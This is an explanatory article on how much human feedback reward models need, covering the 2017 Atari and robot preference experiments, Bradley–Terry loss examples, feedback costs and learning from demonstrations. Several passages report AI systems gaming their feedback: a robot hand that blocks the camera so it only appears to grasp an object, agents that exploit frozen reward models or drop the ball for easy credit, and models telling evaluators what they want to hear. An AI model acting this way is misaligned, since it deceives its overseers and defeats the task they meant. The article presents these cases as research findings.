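# How much human feedback reward models need: from Atari games to pretrained language models

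## Reward models and how feedback is counted

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score the behaviour of an AI system. Developers use one when they want behaviour that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a simulated robot's backflip or a helpful answer to a question. People judge a sample of the system's behaviour, the reward model learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions replace human judgements during the rest of training. Researchers at the AI labs OpenAI and DeepMind made the method work with large neural networks in 2017, on Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI later used it to turn the language model GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Because human attention is scarce, researchers have been trying ever since to work out how much of it a reward model needs and how to get by with less.

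### Why a person cannot score every step

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment. At each step, it receives an observation, such as a few video frames, takes an action, and gets back a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

An Atari game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg have no built-in score. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) warned that a hand-written approximation of the reward often produces behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person who wrote it. A person could instead watch the agent and assign the rewards, but deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The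 Atari agents in the 2017 experiments trained for 50 million steps, or about 926 hours at 15 steps per second of play. Someone watching forty hours a week would need more than five months to score one run of one game.

### The reward-learning loop

Christiano and colleagues got round this by running three processes at once. In the first, the policy plays while a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise predicted reward. In the second, software cuts one- to two-second clips of the play and shows them in pairs to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie, or clicks "can't tell". The third trains the reward model on these answers, and its updated scores are then used to train the policy. Because the clips come from a changing policy, later comparisons cover behaviour that did not exist when training began.

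*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) described reward modeling as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. This separation saves human feedback because people's answers train only the reward model, while the policy can practise against that model for hundreds of hours using only computing time. The person also doesn't have to know which joystick movement led to a good result, because the policy learns that in training.

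One reason to ask people for comparisons instead of scores is that Christiano and colleagues found people gave consistent comparisons much more easily. *Efficient feedback*, on the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds that judges can keep comparing as the system improves, whereas they would have to keep readjusting a scale of scores. The drawback is that a comparison contains less information than a rating, as *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) points out.

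The loop is the same for language models, except that the two clips become two answers to the same prompt and the policy is the model that wrote them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind use Gemma language models and still fit their reward model with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used.

### One comparison, worked through

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way of ranking items from paired comparisons. Chess ratings rest on a similar idea: the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward the model predicts at step $t$, given observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$, and $R_i$ for the sum of those predictions over clip $i$. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

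$$\hat P[1 \succ 2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the answers people actually gave as probable as possible. Formally, it minimises the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \Big( \mu(1) \log \hat P[1 \succ 2] + \mu(2) \log \hat P[2 \succ 1] \Big)$$

where the sum runs over all recorded comparisons and $\mu$ holds the answer: (1, 0) if the person chose clip 1, (0, 1) for clip 2, and (½, ½) for a tie. Pairs marked "can't tell" drop out.

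Suppose the reward model gives clip 1 of Pong a total of 1.2 and clip 2 a total of 0.2. The difference $R_1 - R_2$ is 1, so the predicted chance that the person picks clip 1 is 0.73. If the person picks clip 1, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person picks clip 2, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. The unexpected choice also has a larger effect on the update, because the slope of the loss with respect to $R_1 - R_2$ is 0.73 in size, compared with 0.27 for the expected choice. If the person picks clip 2 and the update moves the totals to 0.8 and 0.6, the predicted chance of clip 1 falls to 0.55, and the loss for the same answer would be 0.80.

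A single label gives a reward model little information. It compares the total reward of two clips, each 25 steps long in the Atari experiments, and only other comparisons can show which steps earned the reward. The label also doesn't record how much better one clip is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, observed that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. To learn the difference, the model needs other comparisons that link these clips through clips with rewards in between.

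The formula also assumes that people judge a clip by adding up what happens in it, which isn't quite how they judge. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people's choices also depended on where a clip started and ended. When the researchers fitted the summing formula to their first batch of answers, the resulting policy did worse than one acting at random, and they collected a second batch solely to help the formula. A wrong assumption about how people judge can therefore increase the number of labels needed. Christiano and colleagues had partly guarded against this by telling their contractors to judge only what they saw happen in the clip and to ignore how the agent had got there.

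### Five units for one budget

The feedback budget is the total human input that goes into a reward model. Researchers report it in several units, and the choice makes a surprising difference. This is the budget for one Atari game in the 2017 experiments:

| Unit | Human input | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 5,500 | 700 for a simulated robot task |
| Human time | about 5 hours | about 926 hours of play |
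| Money | about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage | about 25 dollars of computing |
| Information | about 5,500 bits at one bit per choice | a paragraph of plain text |
| Share of experience | 275,000 steps shown to a person | 50 million steps in all |

The last row suggests that the method needs very little human feedback, since people saw about half of one per cent of what the agent did. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction in feedback at roughly three orders of magnitude. Dividing total steps by steps shown gives a factor of about 180, while dividing total steps by the number of clicks gives about 9,000, so the "share of experience" depends heavily on which of these is counted.

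Human labelling already costs slightly more than computing. Christiano and colleagues saw the near-parity as good news, because it meant that further savings on labels would soon stop mattering. That is true when people on minimum wage judge two-second clips, but it would not be true for a task where each judgement takes an expert an afternoon.

The same experiment looks wasteful when measured in bits. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, and Ibarz and colleagues, who assumed 750 comparisons an hour, complained that preferences yield "only a few hundred bits per hour per human". The contractors' guide to the game BeamRider told them in ten words to shoot the enemy ships and not get shot. After reading it and playing for five minutes, they could start judging clips, but teaching the reward model the same idea took hours of comparisons.

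Comparisons are the most common unit and the easiest to misread, because they vary so much in size. Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip but less per frame from longer clips. Long clips therefore reduce the number of comparisons needed, while short ones may save the judge's time. They also collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier work that had people rank whole runs, using less than ten times as much human time. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which deals with robots that work alongside people, accordingly treats time per query as a separate measure of feedback volume.

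Prices vary even more. The 2017 figures work out at about 0.7 cents per comparison. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates 1.30 dollars for one human-labelled example for training a chat model, based on crowdworker costs reported in 2022. That is about 180 times as much, and at that rate the 5,500 Atari comparisons would have cost over 7,000 dollars. The paper estimates that an example both written and labelled by language models costs one to two cents, which is still more than a human comparison cost in 2017. However, the 2017 comparisons covered two-second clips of games such as Pong, while the newer examples are whole conversations.

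OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reports that fine-tuning InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3, and about 20,000 hours of human feedback. Those hours equal ten people working full time for a year, or the feedback needed to train agents on some 4,000 Atari games. It is hard to say whether InstructGPT needed more or less feedback per task than the Atari agents, because it handles instructions of every sort and there is no agreed way of counting them.

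Some feedback counts include no new human judgments. Asghari and colleagues report using fewer than 20,000 choices to match the performance that a standard method reached with 200,000, but a simulated judge made those choices. The judge was a large reward model trained on real human feedback. The result concerns label efficiency, meaning how good the policy becomes for a given number of comparisons. It does not measure how long people would take to make those comparisons or how consistent they would be.

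### "Amount of feedback" as an open problem

Leike and colleagues describe five challenges in taking reward models from games to complex work. The first is the amount of feedback. The others are feedback distribution (the reward model must also be right about situations unlike those people judged), reward hacking (the policy exploits loopholes in the reward model), unacceptable outcomes (some mistakes must not happen even once), and the reward-result gap (a policy may fail to do what the reward model rewards, even when the reward model is correct). Addressing them all draws on the same limited supply of feedback. For example, one remedy for reward hacking is to search for loopholes deliberately and have people label what the search finds, but Leike and colleagues warned that this could require more data than is feasible to collect.

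Leike and colleagues argued that, given unlimited data from the right distribution, a large enough model could learn the correct reward function, even if the model were just a lookup table. Whether a reward model can become accurate enough with the labels a realistic budget buys depends on how well it generalizes to behaviour nobody has judged. The better it generalizes, the fewer labels it needs. They had fairly large budgets in mind. In a footnote, they estimated that manually annotating every film over forty minutes long on the Internet Movie Database, about 500,000 hours of footage, would cost around 50 million dollars.

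A good deal of later work takes the reward model's ability to generalize as given and tries to use the labels more efficiently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats collecting feedback as an experimental design problem of choosing which comparisons to request, and from which annotators, under a limited budget. Leike and colleagues also asked what might change how the model generalizes, and offered two conjectures.

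One hopeful possibility is that an agent effective at a broad range of real-world tasks has already had to learn concepts close to the ones people want to teach it, such as fairness, cooperation, or what other people are thinking. People would then only need to point to those concepts, which could take far less feedback than teaching them from scratch. The Atari reward model, by contrast, began with random weights and had to learn from clicks both what a ship was and that shooting one was good.

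Leike and colleagues also warn about inductive bias, the built-in leanings that make a learner settle on one rule when several fit the data equally well. An agent that does not share human leanings may solve a task in ways no person would expect or want. They cite adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that make a network's answer completely wrong. They also note that common network designs extrapolate linearly, so the predicted reward can approach plus or minus infinity far from the training data. More labels of the ordinary kind would not fix that, and the designers may have to build in the right bias.

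Both conjectures could be true of the same system. OpenAI argued in 2022 that language models come "preloaded" with a lot of knowledge about human values from internet text, which is roughly what the hopeful conjecture requires. But in the same document, OpenAI raised the concern that models might learn to tell their evaluators what they want to hear. A model trained on internet text presumably has both a concept of truth and a concept of what pleases a judge. Where the judge cannot tell true answers from pleasing ones, the labels will not separate them either, and collecting more labels from the same judge does not help.

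Leike's later assessment is similarly mixed. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he reports that simple interventions now steer Anthropic's models very effectively, which fits the hopeful conjecture, though he does not say how many labels they require. He also reports little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear test of success, after a good part of a year's work. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies an intermediate case, where experts can still judge the work well, but only for a small number of outputs.

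## The first experiments: hundreds to thousands of comparisons per task

Researchers were training agents on people's rankings well before 2017, with far fewer rankings than Christiano and colleagues used that year. Those earlier agents worked on small problems, where a few numbers could describe what happened in a run. Christiano and colleagues wanted to know whether comparisons could also train deep neural networks to control simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and to play games from pixels alone, and how much human time that would take.

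### What earlier systems asked of people

In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an expert watched an agent's whole attempt at a task and said whether it beat the best attempt so far. The program used the answers to estimate how much the expert would value other attempts, chose a new policy to show, and repeated the process. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to produce a competent policy on two test problems: a simulated cancer treatment, and mountain car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. This was partly because the program had little to learn. It sorted the agent's sensor and motor readings into typical situations, described each attempt by the share of time spent in each, and fitted a single weight per situation.

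Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), asked about pairs of short clips instead, usually ten steps long. Both clips in a pair started from the same state, so any difference between them came from the policies. The questions were answered by a program that knew the policy the agent was supposed to learn. Christiano and colleagues also asked about pairs of clips in 2017, but their task was harder because the judges were people and the clips they compared mostly began in different situations.

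TAMER, a system by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone, had already fitted a reward model to human feedback, but a person had to rate the agent while watching it act. This is practical only if the agent learns within the time someone is willing to watch, which rules out an Atari agent that needs over 900 hours of play.

In the conference version of their paper, Christiano and colleagues estimate that ranking whole runs takes about ten times as much human time per answer as comparing short clips. They give an overall ratio of a hundred times the comparisons for less than ten times the human time, which is only roughly right. Compared with two dozen rankings, 700 comparisons for a robot task is about 30 times as many, for about 3 times the human time. The 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game are about 230 times as many, for about 23 times the human time.

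### How the 2017 experiments worked

The experiments used seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In the robotics tasks, the agent balances pendulums, reaches for a dot with an arm, or makes a simple body hop, walk, swim or run. All fifteen tasks have a built-in reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used only to measure how well the agent had learned.

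Christiano and colleagues removed cues that could have revealed the reward. In the standard robot simulations, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which reveals something about the task, so they removed these early endings. They also blacked out the score in every Atari game, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider, and the speedometer in the driving game Enduro, because a reward model could have learned to infer the reward from these displays. With such cues left in, the experiments would have underestimated how much human feedback the tasks required.

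Contractors who didn't know the algorithm supplied most of the comparisons. They averaged 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, so 700 took roughly 35 to 60 minutes.

With so few labels, a neural network can easily memorise them without learning what they have in common. The researchers trained three reward models at once, each on its own random resample of the labels, and averaged their normalised outputs. They also used disagreement among the three to choose which clips to show people, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. For each model, they kept about 37% of the labels out of training to check for memorisation. If the model's error on these labels rose too far above its training error, the software increased a penalty on large weights.

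The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. As Ibarz and colleagues write it, the predicted chance $\hat P$ that a person prefers a given clip becomes

$$\hat P_e = 0.9\,\hat P + 0.05$$

The correction has little effect on close calls but a large one when a judge presses the wrong key. Suppose the reward model puts clip 1 ahead of clip 2 by 10 points and the judge picks clip 2. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, the loss is 10 and its slope with respect to the gap is almost 1, the maximum, so a single slip can strongly affect training. With the correction, the predicted chance of that answer never drops below 5%. The loss is then about 3 and the slope about 0.0008, so the slip has almost no effect. Because random answers are wrong half the time, assuming that 10% of answers are random amounts to assuming a 5% error rate. Ibarz and colleagues later measured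 human judges' error rate at between 5% and 10%.

The requests for labels came thick and fast at the start and then thinned out. For a robot task, the first quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. For an Atari game it was the first 500, and after $T$ steps of training the rate was roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

By 5 million steps the labeling rate has halved, and by 45 million it is a tenth of its starting value. Applying the formula smoothly to a run of 50 million steps puts nearly half of the remaining 5,000 labels in the first fifth of training and about 8% in the last fifth. The reward model needs to be reasonably good early on, because a bad one can send the policy in a direction it doesn't recover from. It also needs some fresh labels later, when the agent reaches parts of the game that nobody has judged.

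The Atari software kept only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. By the end of a run, the reward model was training on just over half of the 5,500 labels people had supplied.

### What the comparisons bought

| Task | Human comparisons | Human time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight robot tasks | 700 each | 35 to 60 minutes each | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
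| Seven Atari games | 5,500 each | about 5 hours each | Mixed: fails on Qbert, beats the baseline on Enduro |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | 900 | under an hour | Flips repeatedly and lands upright |
| Running on one leg | 800 | under an hour | Moves forward on one leg |
| Driving level with traffic in Enduro | about 1,300 | 1 to 2 hours at 3 to 5 seconds each | Stays level much of the time, but changes of background confuse it |

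The gap between 700 and 5,500 is probably largely due to what the reward model had to learn. On the robot tasks, a small network with two layers of 64 units was enough, and the true rewards are simple formulas in distances, positions and speeds. Christiano and colleagues say they could have used a simpler method if these had been the only tasks. On Atari, a larger network also had to learn visual features from raw pixels.

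Learning to drive level with traffic in Enduro also started from pixels, but it took only 1,300 comparisons. Matthew Rahtz, a programmer who reproduced the experiment, suggests in the notes to the code, *learning from human preferences*, that the reward model may have succeeded largely by memorising examples, because a person training Enduro ends up judging almost every position the car can take on the track. If Rahtz is right, the low count is weak evidence of how well such a model generalises, and it wouldn't apply to a task with too many situations to cover.

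Nobody had a reward function for the last three behaviours in the table, and these are closest to how developers would use the method. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives more detail on the backflip. The policy practised for about 70 simulated hours while a person judged clips totalling about 45 minutes. Writing a reward function by hand, using the robot's backward roll, its height and a few other terms, took longer, at two hours. The robot trained on that function also flipped, but less elegantly.

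The researchers themselves were the judges in these three cases, and they knew exactly what they wanted and how the algorithm worked. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) say in *Learning through human feedback* that the system can learn the backflip from a non-expert's feedback, but the experiment didn't test that.

OpenAI also describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture so that judges could estimate depth.

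### Atari, game by game

The Atari results are harder to read, partly because of what looks like a slip in the paper. Christiano and colleagues write that they compared human feedback on Atari with 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a simulated judge, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher hidden reward. Those are the counts for the robot tasks. The same passage goes on to discuss Atari agents with 3,300 simulated labels, and Ibarz and colleagues list approximate scores for agents with 3,300 and 5,500:

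| Game | 3,300 simulated labels | 5,500 simulated labels | Against training on the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Qbert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both have difficulty |

The list leaves out Space Invaders, where the agent often cleared the first level but never matched an agent trained on the game's score. Two thirds more labels made no visible difference in four of the six games, but raised the score in Qbert by a factor of 2.6. The Pong score was already close to the maximum of 21. Christiano and colleagues report a score of 50 in Breakout "with enough labels", so even more labels would presumably have helped there.

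Agents scored zero on Enduro for another reason. They earn reward by overtaking other cars, which an agent that steers at random hardly ever does. The simulated judge therefore had almost no overtaking to reward, however many comparisons it answered. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to a different learning algorithm, DQN, agents trained with simulated labels scored about 1,600. The number of labels a task needs thus depends on how the policy explores as well as on the reward model.

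### Human judges against simulated ones

On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels were between half as efficient as simulated ones and equally efficient, so 700 human labels were at least as useful as about 350 error-free simulated ones. On most Atari games, 5,500 human labels performed as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as the 3,300 simulated labels in the table, which is 40% fewer.

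The researchers offer several explanations for the shortfall on Atari. People make mistakes, and contractors labelling the same run may disagree. Contractors also worked at uneven rates, so one narrow stretch of the agent's behaviour could get many labels while the next got few. Better scheduling would help with this last problem without requiring more comparisons. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, although simulated labels worked well. The clips may be too short and confusing for a person to judge.

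Human feedback did better than the built-in reward in two tasks. In Ant, a four-legged robot is supposed to run to the right. The contractors had instructions to prefer a robot that was standing upright and to use speed as the tie-breaker, and standing turned out to be a useful step towards running. The built-in reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. In Enduro, people tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, even if the agent didn't manage it. The agent could therefore start improving long before it could score, and it outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true score.

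Researchers call this reward shaping: giving credit for steps on the way to a goal. On Ant at least, much of the shaping came from the written instructions, so comparing human and simulated judges there partly means comparing two definitions of the task. Shaping can also happen without human labels. With 1,400 simulated labels, the robot agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to give credit to whatever usually comes before a high reward, though in the conference version they add that the scale of the rewards or a training setting might explain the result. Rahtz noticed something similar in Pong, where a reward model trained on simulated labels seemed to give a small reward each time the agent hit the ball.

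All of these ratios are rough, because the researchers ran each task only once with human feedback but averaged five runs (robots) or three (Atari) with simulated feedback. A twofold difference between a human run and a simulated average could be partly luck. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports that when he reran a very simple task with settings that had worked before, they succeeded in only one run out of three.

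Later studies also give no fixed exchange rate between human and simulated labels. *Uni-RLHF* (2024) collected 2,000 crowd comparisons per Atari game and trained agents on recorded play. Crowd labels beat simulated ones, but in Boxing and Enduro the differences were small next to the variation between runs. The gap was large only in Breakout, where agents scored 33.5 with crowd labels and 3.0 with simulated ones, while an agent trained on the true score reached 79.9. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* compared the two kinds of label on a simulated robot that had to stand, walk and run. Simulated labels were a good substitute for human ones only in some circumstances, but the resulting policies could perform about equally well even when the two sets of labels did not agree closely. A labeller's error rate alone therefore seems a poor guide to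 how many extra labels that labeller will need to supply.

### The same labels, spent differently

Christiano and colleagues also tested their method by removing one component at a time and retraining with simulated labels. In the most instructive test, they collected all the labels at the start. The Atari agents in this test had about as many labels as the others, but all of those labels were for the behaviour of an untrained policy.

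In Pong, collecting labels only at the start of training sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, repeating the same sequence of moves in extremely long rallies. An untrained Pong player loses most of its points, so the early clips presumably showed many misses and few winning shots, and the reward model learned little about scoring. As the policy improved, it reached situations that no labels covered. Leike, Martic and Legg explain that the reward model's predictions can be too high in such situations, and the policy is then trained to seek them out. Collecting labels throughout training avoids this because people can judge new behavior as it appears, but it requires someone to be available for as long as the training runs.

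A second test, on the robot tasks only, replaced clips with single frames. The reward model would have needed many more comparisons to do equally well. The researchers settled on clips of one to two seconds, the shortest length at which judging time was still roughly proportional to clip length. With shorter clips, judges spend most of their time working out what they are looking at, so cutting the length saves almost no time. Judging time for longer clips grows roughly in line with their length, while each additional frame improves the model less.

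One test trained the reward model on each clip's exact total reward instead of on which of two clips was better. Although a total carries more information than a comparison, the model did much worse on the robot tasks, because the size of the rewards varied so much that predicting them was harder than predicting which of two was larger. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. More detailed feedback reduces the number of labels needed only if the model can use the extra detail. The test also used exact scores, whereas a person's scores would contain errors.

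Agents could learn some tasks without every part of the original design. Rahtz trained agents to play Pong from simulated labels and to drive alongside other cars in Enduro from human labels, using a single reward model, randomly chosen clips and a constant labelling rate. These are among the easier tasks, so the omitted parts may still have helped on others.

### Were further savings worth having?

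Christiano and colleagues wrote that they were "already hitting diminishing returns" on reducing the number of labels, which is reasonable given their own figures. Paying someone the minimum wage to watch all 926 hours of play would cost about 6,700 dollars. Using the reward model reduced that to 36 dollars, and a further tenfold cut in labels would save only another 32 dollars.

The conclusion depends heavily on how fast people answer. At the minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost as much as the 25 dollars of computing if each takes 2.5 seconds. The researchers assumed about 3.6 seconds. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues used, 750 labels an hour, the labour costs about 48 dollars. Rahtz needed about an hour for the first 500 comparisons on Enduro, and at that pace the labour would cost about 72 dollars. But if each judgement took a minute, 5,000 of them would cost about 600 dollars, or 24 times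 the computing. With an expert who charges 100 dollars an hour and needs ten minutes per judgement, they would cost over 80,000 dollars, and halving the number of labels would save far more than any cut in computing.

The figure of 36 dollars also covers only one successful run. Rahtz spent eight months and about 850 dollars on computing to get the reproduction working, and found that labelling speed was the main bottleneck when training Enduro with human feedback. Much of the debugging could use simulated labels because Pong has a score. Labels can't be simulated this way for a task with no score, so each failed run may use up human labels as well as computing time. Developers can save and reuse labels, as Rahtz's code allows, but reused labels describe an older policy's behaviour, which is the condition that led to the endless rallies in Pong.

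The people involved did not all agree on the need for further savings. Leike, Martic and Legg, three of the paper's six authors, wrote in June 2017 that the number of pairs of clips, several hundred to several thousand, "will need to be reduced" for real-world problems. The next day, OpenAI announced that it would keep working on reducing the amount of feedback. The version of the paper in the NeurIPS proceedings omits both the remark about diminishing returns and the footnote with the costs. A year later, Leike, Legg, Dario Amodei and other researchers tried to get more out of each hour of human time on Atari by having a person play the game first.

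## Starting from demonstrations

That work, by Ibarz and colleagues, was motivated by two weaknesses of training on comparisons alone. Judges can only compare what the agent does, and an agent that explores badly gives them little useful behaviour to compare. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game where points are rare, many pairs have no points in either clip, so the judge calls a tie. Comparisons also provide information slowly, at most 750 bits an hour from one judge. Someone playing an Atari game picks one of 18 joystick actions about 15 times a second, or up to 225,000 bits an hour. Most of those choices are predictable from the one before, but even one per cent of that figure is three times the judge's maximum.

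Demonstrations also have drawbacks. The demonstrator has to be able to do the task, whereas a judge only has to recognise a good result. An agent that copies a person can't get much better than that person. Ibarz and colleagues therefore used demonstrations to get the agent started and comparisons to improve on them.

### The protocol

1. An expert game tester plays three to nine episodes of the game.
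2. The policy learns to imitate the recordings. It estimates the value of each possible action, and training pushes the expert's action above the others by a fixed margin.
3. The imitating policy plays, and a judge compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
4. As an option, the software pairs each of those 1,000 clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the better one. This adds 1,000 labels without any human work.
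5. The reward model trains on all the labels, and the policy then studies the demonstrations a second time, now with predicted rewards attached.
6. The policy plays 100,000 steps and learns from the predicted rewards, the judge compares some of the new clips, and the reward model trains again. This cycle runs 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

The demonstrations stay in memory throughout training, and the policy keeps imitating them while it learns from the reward model. The software picks clips at random because picking those on which several reward models disagreed had not worked better.

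Ibarz and colleagues tested this on nine Atari games. Six came from the 2017 experiments, and they added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. The full schedule had 6,800 labels, and shorter ones had 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133. A simulated judge gave most of the labels, so the figures for human time are estimates based on a rate of 750 labels an hour, plus the length of the recordings.

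### Where demonstrations saved labels

Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels beat an agent with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. This took about 3 hours of human time instead of 9, even including the Qbert recordings, which are unusually long at 84 minutes. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone, and in Hero extra comparisons didn't help without demonstrations. Twenty minutes of expert play, which takes as long as 250 comparisons, allowed agents to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge when 6,800 comparisons had not.

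A fifth of the recorded demonstrations, usually a single episode, improved scores significantly, and half of the demonstrations worked about as well as the full set.

However, the average saving depends a good deal on the choice of games. Of the six games from 2017, only Qbert clearly benefited. The other large gains were in the three games the researchers added for their difficulty. Demonstrations seem to save labels mainly where an agent can't find the rewarding behaviour by itself.

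Adding about 1,000 comparisons was enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Private Eye, however, comparisons seriously damaged what the agent had learned from the expert unless the software also added the automatic labels. Those labels also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

The final scores are less impressive next to the demonstrator's:

| Game | Length of demonstrations | Demonstrator's average | Agent with demonstrations, 6,800 labels and automatic labels | Agent with demonstrations and the true score |
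|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 43 min | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 12 min | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 47 min | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 37 min | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 20 min | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | 20 min | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 12 min | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 84 min | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 64 min | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

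Ibarz and colleagues call the agent superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but their expert lost at Pong by eight points on average. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored less than a tenth as much as the expert. More labels would probably not have closed that gap, since an agent trained on the true score did only somewhat better. The learned reward seems to have lowered the agent's score much more in Seaquest and Hero.

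### Bad demonstrations and misleading judges

In Enduro, demonstrations made the agent worse. The expert was a mediocre driver whose best episode scored 803, while agents without demonstrations reached about 1,600 points. When the researchers phased out the imitation rule during training, Enduro scores rose, but scores in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye fell.

In Breakout, the automatic labels caused the problem. Good players knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. The expert never did this, so the software recorded mediocre play as the better choice.

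In one of the set-ups, which used demonstrations but no automatic labels, human contractors acted as judges. Agents trained on their judgments did about as well as those trained with the simulated judge in most games and better in BeamRider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. This was partly because the contractors tried to help the agent instead of judging only by the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, which the game's score doesn't do, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes got more reward by dropping the ball and making an easy hit on the restart. They also favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, which created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the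 same fruitless behaviour. In the 2017 experiments, similar shaping had helped agents learn to overtake in Enduro. Whether shaping helps seems to depend on whether the step people reward leads to the goal.

Demonstrations did not remove the need to keep labelling during training, either. The researchers froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents found loopholes in the reward models, and their predicted reward rose sharply while their scores collapsed. Such exploits did not last when a judge kept giving feedback during training.

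### Early attempts at pretraining the reward model

The reward model had to learn to interpret the screen from a few thousand labels, and Ibarz and colleagues tried several ways to help it. They reused layers from an image-recognition network trained on CIFAR, a collection of small labelled photographs, and also tried layers with random weights. They report the two results together, as a slight reduction in the labels needed in a few games, so it isn't clear that the photographs helped. They also tried semi-supervised learning, in which the reward model learns from unjudged frames as well as judged ones, but it saved few labels and made training less stable. Copying what the policy had learned about the screen into the reward model also destabilised training.

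The researchers could not tell whether the semi-supervised method was a poor fit for Atari graphics or whether reward learning itself was the obstacle. The method relies on similar inputs having similar labels, but two almost identical frames can deserve very different rewards. These results are weak evidence against pretraining in general, because photographs of everyday things have little in common with an Atari screen, and learning to classify them teaches a network nothing about what a player is trying to do.

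### Later ways of combining the two

Demonstrations also left room for comparisons in later theory. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, showed that a reward function can make the expert's behaviour the best available and still give equal scores to two inferior policies, one of which is far worse than the other. Ranking the behaviours removes this ambiguity. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and each comparison rules out a random half of the candidate weights, the number of comparisons that suffices to remove $x$ per cent of the ambiguity is

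$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

Seven comparisons would then remove 99 per cent. Real comparisons are less well spread, and an Atari reward model does not start with a list of features.

Robots with hand-picked features come closer to this ideal. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), Bıyık, Losey and colleagues used one simulated demonstration to roughly estimate the weights, then asked questions chosen to refine the estimate. With one demonstration, 10 questions worked as well as 30 without one in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 with a robot arm. They also proved that, under their assumptions, collecting demonstrations first is never worse than collecting them last. A demonstration is equally informative at either point, but collecting it first helps in choosing better questions. On the robot arm, where good demonstrations are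 hard to produce, learning was slower with three demonstrations than with one.

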